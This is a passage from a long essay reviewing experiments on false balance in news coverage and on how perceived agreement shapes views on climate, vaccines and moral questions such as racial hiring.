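If the comments pulled readers' impressions of expert opinion toward an even split, that would explain why they mattered mainly where experts agreed. An impression of 93% agreement can move a long way toward even, but opinion on the minimum wage is already close to it. Koehler offers several possible explanations for such a pull.

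People may not take into account how a comment was selected when they decide how much weight to give it. In a 1980 experiment, participants watched an interview with a sadistic prison guard and drew conclusions about guards in general, even though they knew he had been chosen for his unusual cruelty. A reader of the carbon tax comments may likewise know that the dissenter speaks for 2% of the panel and still give his argument too much weight.

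Alternatively, readers who see one comment on each side may picture two camps of about equal size, since people who divide something into two categories tend to assign about half to each. Or the conflict itself may make readers generally less certain. People who hear both sides of a legal case can be less confident in their predictions about it than people who hear only one side, even when their predictions are more accurate.

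Koehler considers a fourth possibility, that uninformative comments dilute the useful information in the table. He thinks this is less likely, because two typical reviews of a film did not blur people's judgments the way two opposed reviews did. But the group that read typical reviews fell between the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either, so the comparison is weak evidence against dilution.

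Someone who favors balance could argue that the comments taught readers something, since a count of experts doesn't show how good the minority's reasons are. The economist who disagreed about taxi fares objected that efficiency is not the same as welfare, a fair point that is partly about values. That could justify more caution about policy, but it gives no reason to think that fewer economists agreed. Even the answers about policy depended partly on the order of the comments. Readers rated the case for relying on the experts at 3.25 out of 5 when the agreeing economist's comment came first, and at 2.87 when the dissenter's did.

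These results support the critics' suspicion that balance misleads even well-informed readers, but not through the reasonable inference that Levy describes. They also count against Veber's confidence that a host can cancel a misleading suggestion by stating the facts.

### Balanced articles without a count

In *Heightening Uncertainty Around Certain Science* (2013), Graham Dixon and Christopher Clarke randomly assigned 327 people to read claims for and against the discredited link between vaccines and autism, only claims against it, only claims for it, or something unrelated. Those who read both sides were less certain that vaccines do not cause autism and more likely to think that experts were divided.

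The pair ran a similar experiment with 320 undergraduates, described in *The effect of falsely balanced reporting of the autism-vaccine controversy* (2013). Readers of the balanced article were less certain that vaccines are safe, thought experts were less certain too, and were less likely to say they would have their future children vaccinated.

Comparing the balanced article with one that only denies a link doesn't show whether readers are responding to the opposing claim itself or to its presentation as one of two sides. The comparison with a flat "no" on racial hiring has the same problem.

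Three experiments on climate change help separate the effect of balance from the effect of the claims being balanced. Imundo and the psychologist David Rapp (2021) showed people *contrarian* views, which reject the scientific consensus, both alone and next to the consensus view. The contrarian views lowered perceived expert consensus even when the consensus view accompanied them. Much of the damage may therefore come from the contrarian claim itself, and adding the consensus view may not undo it.

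The contrarian's expertise made no difference either. This might count against Levy, since readers who were weighing a speaker's credibility should care about credentials, though Levy could answer that the outlet had already vouched for the speaker by including him. To decide between these readings, a researcher would have to vary the outlet as well as the speaker.

Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker (2017), in *Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation*, measured how a balanced article about the climate affects readers' estimates of scientific consensus. Their 714 American participants matched the country's population on gender, age and income. Those who read no article estimated that 68.9% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. Those who read a mock news story that presented mainstream scientists first and contrarian scientists second estimated 63.5%. The true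 figure is about 97%, so both groups' estimates were far too low, and the article accounted for only a small part of the error. The difference between the groups (*d* of about 0.24) was largest among strong supporters of free markets.

Other experiments have had mixed results. Corbett and Durfee (2004) took a newspaper article about a scientific finding and added either studies with opposite results or a comment from an expert who disagreed. According to Koehler, the contrary studies changed readers' sense of how certain the science was, but the expert's comment, which is what reporters are accused of adding out of habit, had no reliable effect. One quotation inside an article may be easier to overlook than the two opposing comments that Koehler placed side by side.

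Jensen and Hurley (2012) gave readers pairs of articles on a scientific controversy that either agreed or disagreed with each other. Disagreement made one issue seem more uncertain and another seem less so. Since disagreement didn't always create doubt, its effect must depend partly on the issue.

The newest of these experiments comes closest to a question of conduct, because it concerns how police treat suspects. It examined *minimization*, an interrogation tactic in which an officer plays down the seriousness of the offense. Psychologists worry that suspects take this as a hint that they will be treated leniently. In *Not every story has two sides*, Han, Snook and Day (2024) told 254 people that expert consensus about the tactic was either high or low, and also gave some of them two opposing arguments. As in Koehler's study, the arguments lowered perceived expert consensus, especially when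 the stated consensus was high. They also reduced support for letting experts testify about the tactic.

The subject is morally charged, but the two arguments concerned a fact about the tactic, and participants did not have to judge whether an officer may mislead a suspect in this way. The experiment therefore shows that Koehler's effect extends to a subject that affects how people are treated. It does not show how balance affects moral judgment. The lower support for testimony still matters in practice, since jurors may need an expert to explain how suspects understand such hints.

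### Adding a sentence about the weight of evidence

Critics of false balance usually recommend adding a weight-of-evidence statement. Imundo and Rapp had some participants read such a statement after the contrarian arguments. These participants showed no drop in perceived expert consensus or in their own belief in climate change, and some measures rose. In an announcement by Northwestern University (2022), Rapp said that if someone reminds people of the consensus, "they take that up and they use it."

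Kohl, Kim and colleagues (2016), in *The influence of weight-of-evidence strategies on audience perceptions of (un)certainty*, concluded more cautiously that describing where experts stand on a disputed scientific claim can reduce some of the uncertainty that conflicting claims produce. Koehler also describes a 2015 experiment by Kortenkamp and Basten, in which saying that one expert held a minority view did not fully remove the effect of balanced coverage.

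Imundo and Rapp's finding that a weight-of-evidence statement worked and Koehler's finding that exact percentages failed may both be correct. Koehler compared people who saw the percentages and the comments with people who saw only the percentages. A weight-of-evidence statement could raise perceived consensus above what people thought before they read anything, even if the opposing quotation kept it lower than the statement alone would have.

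In an experiment by Cook and colleagues, some participants read about the 97% consensus among climate scientists before they read the balanced article. They estimated agreement at 86.1%, 17 points higher than people who read nothing. However, no group read about the consensus without the balanced article, so the experiment cannot show whether the article still lowered the estimates of participants who read both.

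Even a successful statement of scientific consensus may change little else. Rode, Iqbal and colleagues (2021), in *Using a News Article to Convey Climate Science Consensus Information*, tested one in a realistic place, the second-to-last paragraph of a news story about how climate change will make beer more expensive. Their 1,048 participants read the story with or without the consensus paragraph, read a one-line statement of the consensus, or answered the questions before reading anything.

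The paragraph raised estimates of agreement among climate scientists from 80.9% to 84.6% (*d* = 0.23). The one-line statement raised them to 86.1%, which was not significantly different from the paragraph's result. Neither changed belief in climate change, expectations of personal harm or support for action. They also did not change how strongly people agreed that a "vast majority" of climate scientists blame humans, though agreement was already so high that it had little room to rise.

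In an earlier pilot with 472 students, articles that mentioned the consensus did raise belief in climate change compared with no article. The main study deserves more weight because it was larger and its participants were more varied, but they were also unusually convinced of climate change already. The experimenters kept the story on the screen for at least a minute, whereas many ordinary readers would never reach the second-to-last paragraph. The beer story also quoted no contrarian, so the study shows what a consensus sentence can do in a news article, but not whether it can offset the effect of quoting a contrarian.

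### Numbers in the studio and a warning beforehand

Broadcasters can also let the guest list reflect the evidence. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) reports three preregistered experiments on this approach with 887 people, mostly German university students. Participants read about a vaccine against "dysomeria" and then watched a mock television discussion of it. The disease was invented, so nobody had an opinion about it beforehand.

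In all three experiments, hearing someone attack the vaccine reduced support for it and willingness to get it. A rebuttal from a defender reduced the damage, but it made no reliable difference whether the panel had three defenders and three deniers or five defenders and one denier. In the second and third experiments, at least 80% of participants remembered exactly how many defenders there had been, so most had noticed. In the third experiment, all the guests spoke, and having more defenders still did not reliably help.

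This result counts against the idea that people err because they see one person on each side, since a panel of five to one should then have helped. But Schmid and colleagues measured attitudes and intentions, not perceived consensus, and the students may have realized that most experts favored the vaccine without changing their own view. Rode and colleagues describe an experiment in which a television sketch with one climate skeptic and a roomful of climate scientists did influence viewers' beliefs. In that sketch the host also explained the scientific consensus, which adding defenders to a panel does not do by itself.

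A warning helped in the German experiments. Before the discussion, some participants read a general explanation of how false balance can mislead an audience, which did not say that the coming discussion was an example. In the second experiment, the warning reduced the damage to attitudes, intentions and confidence in the vaccine. In the third, it protected intentions and confidence but had no significant effect on attitudes. The benefits were small, explaining at most about 4% of the variation in how people changed. Cook and colleagues found a similar effect on perceived consensus. People who first read how the tobacco industry had staged a fake debate to confuse the public, and then read the balanced climate article, estimated agreement at 70.0%, about the same as people who had read no article.

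These warnings are close to the disclaimer Veber has in mind, and they support his view more than Koehler's experiments do. People may correct for balance more easily when someone explains why the format misleads than when they get the right number and must work out for themselves how to use it.

### From perceived consensus to personal belief

The experiments agree better about perceived expert consensus than about what happens to readers' own views.

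| Experiment | Comparison | Perceived expert consensus | Reader's own view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koehler, economics | Count plus two comments, against count alone | Fell where experts agreed | Asked, but no effect of the comments reported |
| Dixon and Clarke, vaccines | Balanced article, against one-sided or unrelated articles | Fell | Less certain that vaccines do not cause autism |
| Cook and colleagues, climate | Balanced article, against no article | Fell by 5.4 points | No significant change |
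| Schmid and colleagues, invented vaccine | Before and after a televised debate | Not measured | Support and intention fell |
| Rode and colleagues, climate | Article with a consensus paragraph, against the same article without it | Rose by 3.7 points | No significant change |

The *gateway belief model* is the usual theory of how perceived scientific agreement affects support for climate action. In this model, people who come to see more agreement among scientists become more convinced that climate change is real and caused by humans, which makes them worry about it more and so support action against it. The effect gets smaller at each step. If the model is right, false balance should make people see less agreement, and so reduce their belief, worry and support for action.

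In *The gateway (mis)belief model*, Logemann, Rode and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed two earlier experiments to test the reverse sequence. Participants had read about a petition in which more than 31,000 Americans with science degrees supposedly rejected human-caused climate change. The petition is a direct attack on the consensus, so its effects may well be larger than those of a balanced article.

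In the larger experiment, with 755 people, those who read about the petition estimated scientific agreement at 63.1%, compared with 72.4% in the control group. Their support for action also fell, but only from 5.44 to 5.24 on a seven-point scale. When Logemann and colleagues combined their data, a drop of one standard deviation in perceived scientific consensus was associated with a drop of 0.15 standard deviations in belief that humans cause climate change and 0.14 in support for action. They found no reliable link between perceived consensus and belief that climate change is happening.

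These figures help explain why Cook and colleagues found no significant change in belief. Their balanced article lowered perceived consensus by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Multiplying that by 0.15 gives an expected fall in belief of about 0.04 standard deviations, which only a study many times larger could reliably detect. Acceptance of human-caused warming fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.25, but a study of that size would miss a real change that small more often than not. The result is compatible with either no effect on belief or a small one.

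It is also uncertain whether perceiving less scientific agreement makes people doubt climate change. Logemann and colleagues randomly assigned people to read about the petition, but they could not randomly assign beliefs about scientific agreement. Some participants may have become doubtful about climate change first and then lowered their estimate of scientific agreement to match. The same problem applies to Dixon and Clarke's finding that perceived division among experts accounted for the effect of balanced coverage on readers' certainty.

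There is less doubt that messages about scientific consensus change how much consensus people perceive. In *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* (2018), Kerr and Wilson told some people that agreement was high, which raised their estimates from about 79% to 92%, and told others that it was relatively low, which lowered their estimates from 79% to 67%. In *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024), about 3,500 people read a consensus message and a similar number did not. The message raised perceived consensus (*d* = 0.47), and the effect was positive in every country.

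The second step is less dependable. Logemann and colleagues cite several meta-analyses, including one from 2025, in which consensus messages also had positive effects on people's own attitudes. But they note that in two German studies the messages raised perceived consensus without changing other attitudes to climate change. All of this research tests messages about consensus, so it can't show how much a balanced article changes belief.

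The results on vaccines conflict. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* (2015) found that a consensus message raised perceived agreement (*d* = 0.60) and reduced belief in a link between vaccines and autism (*d* = 0.55), but its control group had only 43 people. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* (2024) found that people who perceived more scientific consensus supported vaccination more. Messages raised perceived consensus by about 10 percentage points, but the experiments gave no evidence that this increased support.

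Prior opinion may account for much of the difference between topics. Balance and denial did the most damage to people's own views about dysomeria, which the students knew only from what the experimenters had told them. They did less damage to views about climate change, on which most Americans have taken a side. A balanced article can also persuade readers through the argument it contains, and this need not depend on what they think experts believe. These results suggest that when people are already sure about a moral question, balanced coverage would change their perception of agreement more than their own beliefs.

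### Questions without a count

In each of these experiments, researchers can check readers' answers against a known number, or at least a known majority of experts. A person who puts agreement among climate scientists at 63% is wrong by more than 30 points. The same check works for matters of judgment. In Koehler's experiment with film reviews, critics were judging quality, but readers could still be right or wrong about how far the critics agreed. A researcher could in principle test readers' estimates of agreement among ethicists on racial hiring in the same way. But people who accept a climate scientist's authority may not accept an ethicist's, so even a large change in how much they think ethicists agree might not change their own views.

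The experiments also mostly measure effects a few minutes after a single article or debate. Critics of balanced coverage worry about years of it, and the effect of one article could fade by the next day or build up with repetition. Koehler's third film experiment hints at a buildup. People who read opposed reviews of ten films in a row gave much lower estimates of how much film critics agree in general than people who saw only the counts. But they were partly reporting what they had just read, since each pair consisted of the most positive and the most negative review. Regular readers might also learn that an outlet quotes two sides about everything, and stop drawing conclusions from the practice.

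Perceived disagreement among experts most closely resembles the perceived openness of a moral question. It differs from the acceptability of voicing a view, since a reader could decide that doctors are divided about vaccines and still think it disgraceful to frighten parents. In their first experiment, Schmid and colleagues asked participants whether they would donate to an invented anti-vaccination campaign. The answers did not differ by the balance of the panel or by whether anyone rebutted the denier, and the researchers dropped the question from the later experiments. None of the main outcomes in these studies measured whether people thought someone deserved criticism for voicing the minority view.

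## Experiments that change how much moral agreement people perceive

Koehler found that a comment from each side can make people see less agreement among experts, even when they are shown the exact count. If this also happens with moral questions, a reader who sees less agreement might decide that the question has no right answer, become more tolerant of people who answer it differently, or do neither. Psychologists have tested for some of these effects by changing how much agreement people perceive. In these studies, "consensus" nearly always means agreement among the public or within a community, not among experts.

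Most of these experiments measure *perceived objectivity*, the extent to which a person thinks a moral question has one correct answer, so that anyone who disagrees must be mistaken. This is nearly the opposite of perceived openness, but a person can think both that a question has one right answer and that reasonable people often get it wrong.

### Agreement and the sense that one answer is right

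The psychologists Geoffrey Goodwin and John Darley measured how objective people consider a moral belief by asking them whether it could be correct and whether someone who disagreed with them about it was mistaken. *The Perceived Objectivity of Ethical Beliefs* (Goodwin and Darley, 2009) reviews their early studies of students at one American university. The students thought it more objectively true that conscious racial discrimination is wrong than that giving a tenth of one's income to charity is good.

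In a later study, participants rated how objective they considered twelve moral beliefs, on subjects including cheating, flag burning, a risky swim to rescue someone, and abortion. They also guessed what percentage of Americans would agree with each. Across the twelve beliefs, the correlation between perceived consensus and perceived objectivity was 0.84, and perceived consensus still predicted perceived objectivity after Goodwin and Darley adjusted for how strongly participants held each belief. People treated their views on abortion and euthanasia as no more objective than rules of social convention.

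Goodwin and Darley pointed out that seeing a moral belief as objective could also make people perceive more agreement about it. Someone who thinks that cheating is objectively wrong may assume that everyone else can see it too. To test whether perceived consensus affects perceived objectivity, they changed how much consensus people perceived in *Why are some moral beliefs perceived to be more objective than others?* (2012). Higher perceived consensus made people rate moral beliefs as more objective. *The Meta-Wisdom of Crowds*, by Sytsma, Muldoon and Nichols, summarizes evidence from this and later experiments that people are more likely to treat a moral claim as true for everyone if they hear that the vast majority agree about it than if they hear that a bare majority do.

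Goodwin and Darley also found that people who saw a belief as objective were more closed to disagreement about it and thought worse of the morals of someone who disagreed. This would supply most of the mechanism that critics of two-sided presentation need, in which readers who see less agreement also see the question as less objective and therefore censure dissenters less. Of these two steps, only the one from perceived agreement to objectivity has experimental support here. The link between objectivity and censure is a correlation, and a strict temperament could lead people both to see beliefs as objective and to censure those who disagree.

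*Can only one person be right?*, by Larisa Heiphetz and Liane Young (2016), gives some reason to doubt that link. They told adults and children aged four to six about pairs of characters who disagreed about morality. Some disagreements were about widely shared beliefs, such as whether it is better to share with someone or to pull someone's hair, and others were about controversial ones, such as whether it is worse to stomp on someone's foot or to hit someone. In the first study, with 84 children and 49 adults, both age groups said much more often that only one character could be right when the belief was widely shared. The difference between widely shared beliefs and controversial beliefs about bad acts was large for children (*d* = 0.81) and larger for adults (*d* = 1.34).

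Those figures don't measure the effect of consensus, because the questions differ in other ways. Sharing is far better than pulling hair, while a stomp and a blow are about equally bad. A participant could think that both characters have a point about the stomp without considering what other people believe.

The second study, with 137 children and 119 adults, is more informative about censure because participants also said which character they liked more. Adults overwhelmingly thought that both characters could be right about whether it is better to help someone with a project or make them cookies. Yet they preferred the character who agreed with them about as often as they did when the disagreement was over a widely shared belief. So a person can accept that both sides may be right and still favor her own side. Heiphetz and Young also asked 110 of the participants a question meant to push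 them toward or away from objectivism, to test whether this changed their feelings about people who disagreed. The question had no significant effects, though such a brief prompt may have been too weak to test the idea.

### Whether agreement is good evidence

Ayars and Nichols (2020), in *Rational learners and metaethics*, defend the inference from consensus to universal truth, meaning truth that holds for everyone and not only relative to a culture or person. If a question has one answer and people have some ability to find it, most of them should agree, whereas they are more likely to disagree if the answer varies with their standards. Near-unanimity is therefore some evidence of a single answer.

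To illustrate how strong this evidence could be, suppose that when a question has a single answer, each person has a 90% chance of finding it, and that otherwise people choose between two answers at random. Ten people would then split nine to one about 39% of the time if there is a single answer and about 2% of the time if there isn't. Seeing that split should raise an observer's odds that there is a single answer by a factor of about 20, while a five-to-five split should lower them by a factor of about 165. On these assumptions, a reader who mistook a nine-to-one split for an even one, and concluded that the question had no single answer, would have reasoned well from inaccurate information.

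In several experiments, Ayars and Nichols found that people do use consensus in this way. In their final study, however, people who rejected universal truth still regarded highly unusual positions as mistaken. Sytsma and colleagues compare this to the seasons. If 49% of people say it is summer, 49% say it is winter and 2% say it is fall, someone in the 2% should reconsider, even though the season depends on where one lives. A reader who came to see the morality of racial hiring as relative could likewise still think the owner is wrong, as long as she believed that very few people agreed with him. If a two-sided article also raised her estimate of how many people agree, she would lose that reason for thinking him wrong.

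Changing how much agreement people perceive may not affect their view of some moral claims. *Signaling (in)tolerance* (Moss, Montealegre and colleagues, 2025) reports that Ayars and Nichols accept that people find certain issues so "clearly universal" that no level of consensus would change their minds. *Folk moral objectivism* (Sousa, Allard and colleagues, 2021) proposes that people are objectivists about any harmful act they perceive as unjust. Most readers see racial exclusion as such an act, so a fall in perceived consensus might have little effect on their view of the hiring question and more on their view of affirmative action.

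Moss and colleagues doubt that consensus bears on whether a moral claim is objective. Whether everyone agrees that murder is wrong seems to make no difference to whether it is objectively wrong or wrong only from some perspectives. Even a relativist who thinks that murder is wrong *because* people condemn it need not think that a larger majority would make it objectively wrong. But this objection concerns what makes a claim objective, whereas Ayars and Nichols are talking about consensus as evidence of objectivity. People can infer that a claim is objective from the fact that others agree on it, even if the agreement isn't what makes it objective.

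Becklloyd and Sytsma (2019) raise an objection in *Simulating Metaethics* that is harder to answer. Agreement is good evidence only if people reached their views largely independently. Nine people who each thought about a question provide much more evidence than one person with eight imitators. Becklloyd and Sytsma argue that the inference from consensus destroys this independence. Someone who sees wide agreement concludes that the question has a single answer, and if she is in the minority, she should suspect that she is wrong. If she changes her mind to stay consistent, the majority grows, and the next observer sees a stronger consensus that reflects no new thinking. They tested the idea in computer simulations.

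Sytsma and colleagues report a related simulation of 1,000 people, each of whom held one of two moral views and believed either that the question had one right answer or that it didn't. Those who believed in one right answer adopted any view that at least 70% of others seemed to hold. They dropped that belief if neither view seemed to reach 55%, and people without the belief adopted it if one view seemed to reach 95%. When everyone started out believing in one right answer, the population quickly became unanimous unless it was almost exactly evenly split at the start. When nobody started out with that belief, the population became unanimous only if fewer than 32% or more than 64% held a given view at the start.

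In this model, anyone who thinks opinion is evenly divided stops deferring to the majority. A newspaper that made lopsided opinion look evenly divided would therefore help minority views survive, whether right or wrong. But the deference rule is an assumption built into the model, and Sytsma and colleagues say it is an open question whether real people revise their moral views this way.

### Approval of the act itself

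A person could see a question as less objective and still give the same answer to it. Erik Kimbrough and John Thrasher therefore measured how acceptable people found acts, which is closer to what critics fear. They wanted to test *social domain theory*, a psychological theory on which a judgment counts as moral only if it doesn't depend on whether other people agree.

In *Rethinking the moral–conventional divide*, Kimbrough and Thrasher (2025) report two studies with 731 people and six short stories, five of them on subjects that the theory treats as moral. The experimenters varied whether an act fitted the consensus of the community in the story, whether an authority endorsed it, whether it involved harm, and whether the story took place somewhere unfamiliar or in another time. Each participant judged both acts that fitted the consensus and acts that violated it, and predicted other people's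 judgments.

Participants consistently moved their judgments toward the local consensus. They found even harmful acts more acceptable when the community approved, although harm limited how far their judgments moved. An authority's endorsement made a negligible difference. Consensus had more influence when the setting was alien or distant in time.

The result about authorities bears on Levy's argument that an invitation gives a speaker the host's standing. If people care more about what a community approves than about what its authorities approve, a newspaper might influence its readers mainly by changing what they believe about the public. The comparison is loose, though, because the authorities in these stories endorsed an act, while a newspaper that prints two sides endorses neither.

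Community approval can also change what an act is. Picking fruit from a neighbor's tree is theft in a village where people object to it, but acceptable in one where everyone does it. Someone who condemns it only in the first village hasn't given up a moral principle, because the neighbors in the second have in effect given permission. Consensus could even make an act worse. An applicant whom one employer rejects for her race can try another, but if most local employers approve of such rejections, she may find no work. A participant who understood this could judge racial discrimination in hiring more harshly in the town that approved of it.

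There are also reasons to expect a smaller effect from an ordinary newspaper article. Kimbrough and Thrasher's participants judged both acts that fitted the consensus and acts that broke it, which may have drawn their attention to it. Newspaper readers also usually read about their own society, where consensus had less influence than in remote settings. Part of the extra influence in remote settings may come from something other than deference. Moss and colleagues describe evidence from Sousa's team that participants assume people from a distant culture don't fully understand the act in question.

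### Arguing to win and arguing to learn

Fisher, Knobe and colleagues (2017), in *The influence of social interaction on intuitions of objectivity and subjectivity*, changed perceived objectivity without telling participants how many people agree. In their first experiment, 130 Americans had four-minute online chats about controversial topics with someone who held the opposite view. The topics in these experiments included abortion, same-sex marriage, legal marijuana and the teaching of evolution, so not all of them were purely moral. The experimenters told some pairs that the exchange was highly competitive and that they should try to outperform the other person, and told other pairs to cooperate and learn as much as they could.

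Afterward, participants rated on a seven-point scale how much they agreed that, since people have opposite views on the topic, "at least one side must be wrong." In three later experiments, participants only wrote an essay for an expected exchange that never took place.

| What participants did | Average when trying to learn | Average when trying to win | Difference (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussed topics in a chat room | 3.39 | 4.24 | 0.50 |
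| Wrote for an exchange they expected | 4.33 | 4.76 | 0.30 |
| The same, but rated whether there is "an objectively true answer" | 4.85 | 5.33 | 0.32 |
| The same as the second, with a promise of anonymity | 4.08 | 4.65 | 0.38 |

In the second experiment, Fisher and colleagues also asked participants for their position on each topic and their confidence in it. Neither differed significantly between the groups, and average confidence was about 6 out of 7 in both. People who expected to learn from an opponent were about as confident as the others, but less inclined to think one side had to be wrong.

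In another experiment, 199 people expected to talk to someone who disagreed with them about evolution, abortion and gun rights. Half first answered questions as they thought that person would, with a bonus for accuracy, and half answered for themselves. The two groups' objectivity ratings were nearly identical (4.48 and 4.47). This counts against the idea that a two-sided article makes a question seem less objective simply by getting readers to take the other side's perspective.

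A two-sided presentation could encourage people to pick a winner, as in a heated televised debate, or to learn from both sides, as in a calm explainer. If Fisher and colleagues' results apply to audiences, the explainer would lower perceived objectivity more, though critics usually complain about the televised debate. But the participants in those experiments were preparing to argue, and people who only read or watch may adopt neither attitude.

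A separate group of 100 people who argued with nobody gave an average rating of 4.44, close to that of the competitive pairs in the chat room. Fisher and colleagues concluded that trying to learn lowers objectivity ratings and that trying to win does not change them. Moss and colleagues object that nobody measured the same participants before and after arguing, and they explain the pattern differently. In their view, saying that both sides may be right signals tolerance, which is useful in a friendly conversation, while saying that one side must be wrong signals commitment, which is useful among allies. Consensus would then raise objectivity ratings because people who hold a popular view have many allies to impress.

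If that is right, some of these experiments measured how people want to come across more than what they believe. Moss and colleagues did find that people judged relativists more tolerant and objectivists more morally serious. But telling participants that they would be evaluated by someone who agreed or disagreed with them didn't change their ratings of objectivity. The effect that Fisher and colleagues found also persisted when participants were promised anonymity, so signaling is probably not the whole explanation.

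### Majorities and moral conviction

Other psychologists have emphasized how well moral views withstand pressure. They study *moral conviction*, the degree to which a person holds an attitude as a matter of right and wrong. People perceive strongly moralized attitudes as objectively true, and Skitka's (2021) review describes them as "comparatively immune to authority or peer influence." This resistance to peers seems to conflict with Kimbrough and Thrasher's finding that participants moved toward the local consensus even about harm.

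In one of the experiments behind Skitka's view, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012), in *Opposing torture*, recruited students who opposed using techniques such as waterboarding on suspected terrorists. Each student joined what seemed to be an online group of five and saw the opinions of the other four members, who did not exist, before giving her own. In some groups all four supported torture, and in others three supported it and one was slightly opposed. After answering in front of the group, students gave their opinion again in private.

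On a scale from −3 (strong opposition) to +3 (strong support), the 163 students whose answers counted averaged −2.28 beforehand. They later averaged −0.20 in front of the group and −0.23 in private. Eighty percent expressed less opposition than before, 17% expressed the same amount and 2% expressed more. Their private answers hardly differed from their public ones, so most of them don't seem to have been just being polite.

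Students with stronger moral convictions moved somewhat less, but conviction didn't come close to preventing the shift. It explained about 2% of the variation in students' answers after Aramovich and colleagues accounted for their earlier position, their certainty and several other factors. Each extra point of conviction on a five-point scale was associated with about a third of a point more opposition to torture, so the model predicts a gap of about 1.3 points between students at the top and bottom of the scale. The average student moved by about 2 points.

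The average shift may overstate the majority's influence. Aramovich and colleagues admitted only students who opposed torture, and people chosen for fairly extreme answers tend to give milder ones the next time anyway. No comparison group answered twice without seeing a majority. Comparing the two kinds of group gives a cleaner estimate. Students who saw one mild opponent of torture among the four stayed about 0.86 points more opposed than students who saw none. A single moderate ally made a large difference, which counts against the idea that other people's opinions don't affect moral views.

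Other research on moral conformity has found similar effects. *Moral conformity in a digital world* describes an experiment by Kundu and Cummins in which people judging moral dilemmas moved toward the answers of actors posing as fellow participants. It also describes a study in which people conformed less on moral norms than on social norms or norms of decency.

The conflict with Skitka's description is therefore mostly one of emphasis. She found that people with stronger convictions move less than people with weaker ones, which is compatible with Kimbrough and Thrasher's finding that the same people's judgments move when the level of approval changes. Goodwin and Darley measured whether people think a question has one correct answer, and Fisher and colleagues showed that this belief can change while a person's position stays the same. A strongly convinced reader might keep her view of racial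 hiring after seeing that opinion was divided, but become less sure that everyone who disagrees must be mistaken. None of these experiments tested that combination directly.

Aramovich and colleagues describe studies in which Hornsey's team told students that most of their fellow students either shared or opposed their view on a social issue. Students with strong moral convictions expressed stronger intentions to speak out when they believed they were in the minority. In a 2007 study, though, this effect appeared only in students' stated intentions, not in their behavior.

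### From a headcount to a debate

None of these experimenters showed people a two-sided presentation and measured its effect on perceived consensus and moral judgment. They stated how many people agreed, described what a community approved of, or displayed a row of opinions without reasons. A newspaper article reporting that people disagree usually gives no figure, so the reader has to guess how many people are on each side. She also reads arguments from both sides. If the owner's defense of racial hiring seems weak to her, she may finish the article more certain than before that the question has one right answer.

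The experiments on factual disputes can't supply the missing step either, because they mostly measured how much agreement people perceived among experts. A reader might learn from an article that ethicists are divided about affirmative action without changing her estimate of public opinion.

The size of the change also matters. A vast majority and a bare one could easily differ by 40 percentage points, but the balanced climate article that Cook and colleagues tested lowered estimates of scientific agreement by about 5 points. If an article on racial hiring lowered a reader's estimate of public opposition from 95% to 90%, she would still think a vast majority opposed it. On a question where she thought the public was almost evenly split, the same drop could turn a majority into a minority in her estimate.

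## Experiments that show people the other side's moral arguments

A two-sided presentation gives readers some of the reasons people disagree with them, while a headcount shows only how many do. Psychologists have tested how people respond to reasons for a moral position they reject. Most of the texts in these experiments argued for only one side, so the experiments test the critics' claim only indirectly.

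### Opponents who concede a point

People are usually less willing to reconsider an attitude if they hold it on moral grounds. Xu and Petty (2021), in *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for Morally Based Attitudes*, tested whether such people listen more to an opponent who concedes a point to their side. This kind of message argues for one position and only concedes something to the other, so it isn't a two-sided presentation, although psychologists call it "two-sided."

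The first two studies in *When people hold morally-based attitudes* (Young, 2021) had 375 participants in total and covered gun control and whether Nazis should be free to speak in American high schools. People who opposed letting Nazis speak read a message in favor of it. Some read only strong arguments, while others read the same arguments and a concession that some people might consider such a speech "too much" for pupils of that age. Supporters of gun control read similar messages against it.

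Participants then rated how open they were to reconsidering their position. People whose attitudes had a stronger moral basis were less open if they had read only the arguments, but the moral basis made no difference among those who had also read the concession. The results were the same on an issue that divides the public and on one where most people agree, so a large majority on one side doesn't seem to prevent the concession from having this effect.

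The concession had to be respectful to help. An argument against gun control that conceded only a feeble point, such as that guns make upsetting loud noises, did no better than one that conceded nothing. In a preregistered study during the Covid-19 pandemic, people who opposed always wearing masks outdoors read a message in favor of it. Those whose version included a concession were more open to wearing masks and said they intended to wear them more often.

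The effect also occurs on less moral topics about which people have strong attitudes for other reasons, such as certainty or political identity. *Two-Sided Messages Promote Openness for a Variety of Deeply Entrenched Attitudes* (Xu and Petty, 2022) found it in three studies with 963 people. Readers seemed to respond because they appreciated the acknowledgement of their view, not because they thought better of the speaker in general. This would differ from the process Levy describes, in which the audience gives a speaker more credibility. In 2024, Xu and Petty reported that a concession helped more at the end of the message than at the beginning.

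These studies measured willingness to reconsider, which differs from perceived openness. Someone may think reasonable people could answer the abortion question either way but have no intention of reconsidering it themselves. Willingness to reconsider also differs from agreement. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* (2026) notes that Xu and Petty found effects on how open people said they were, but not on their attitudes. Xu and Petty regard openness as an important step toward attitude change, but people can become more open without changing their attitudes.

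On the hiring question, a message like theirs might say, "An employer may choose staff on any grounds, because the business is his, although people have good reason to find racial exclusion repugnant." Xu and Petty would compare this with the same message without its last clause. Their results therefore show how an advocate can get people who reject his view to consider it, but not what happens when a writer takes no side.

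A neutral account also states the reader's side respectfully, so it might make her more willing to reconsider than a plain defense of the owner would. But she may appreciate a concession only because it comes from an opponent. She might take a neutral writer's respect for her view for granted, or resent the writer for treating it as equal to a view she despises.

Xu and Petty's results also give some support to the weighted answer. An employer who thinks he may hire by race would read a fair statement of his argument before learning that most people reject it. He should then be more willing to reconsider than after a flat "No," which ignores his argument. Critics who would rather give a verdict may lose the readers they most want to persuade. If the 2024 result applies here, though, the weighted answer would work better with his argument at the end, where other readers might also be more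 likely to remember it.

Evidence about beliefs is less encouraging. *Combining Order and Consistency Effects in Two-Sided Messages* reports three experiments with 1,124 supporters of homeopathy. Messages that mentioned both isolated studies in homeopathy's favor and the scientific consensus against it did not change beliefs more than a message that gave only the consensus. The paper also summarizes older research which found that, compared with one-sided messages, those that mention and refute an opposing argument usually persuade better, while those that mention it without answering it sometimes persuade less well. The weighted answer on hiring says that most philosophers reject the owner's argument but doesn't explain why, so adding their reasons would probably improve it.

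### Respect for opponents and acceptance of their view

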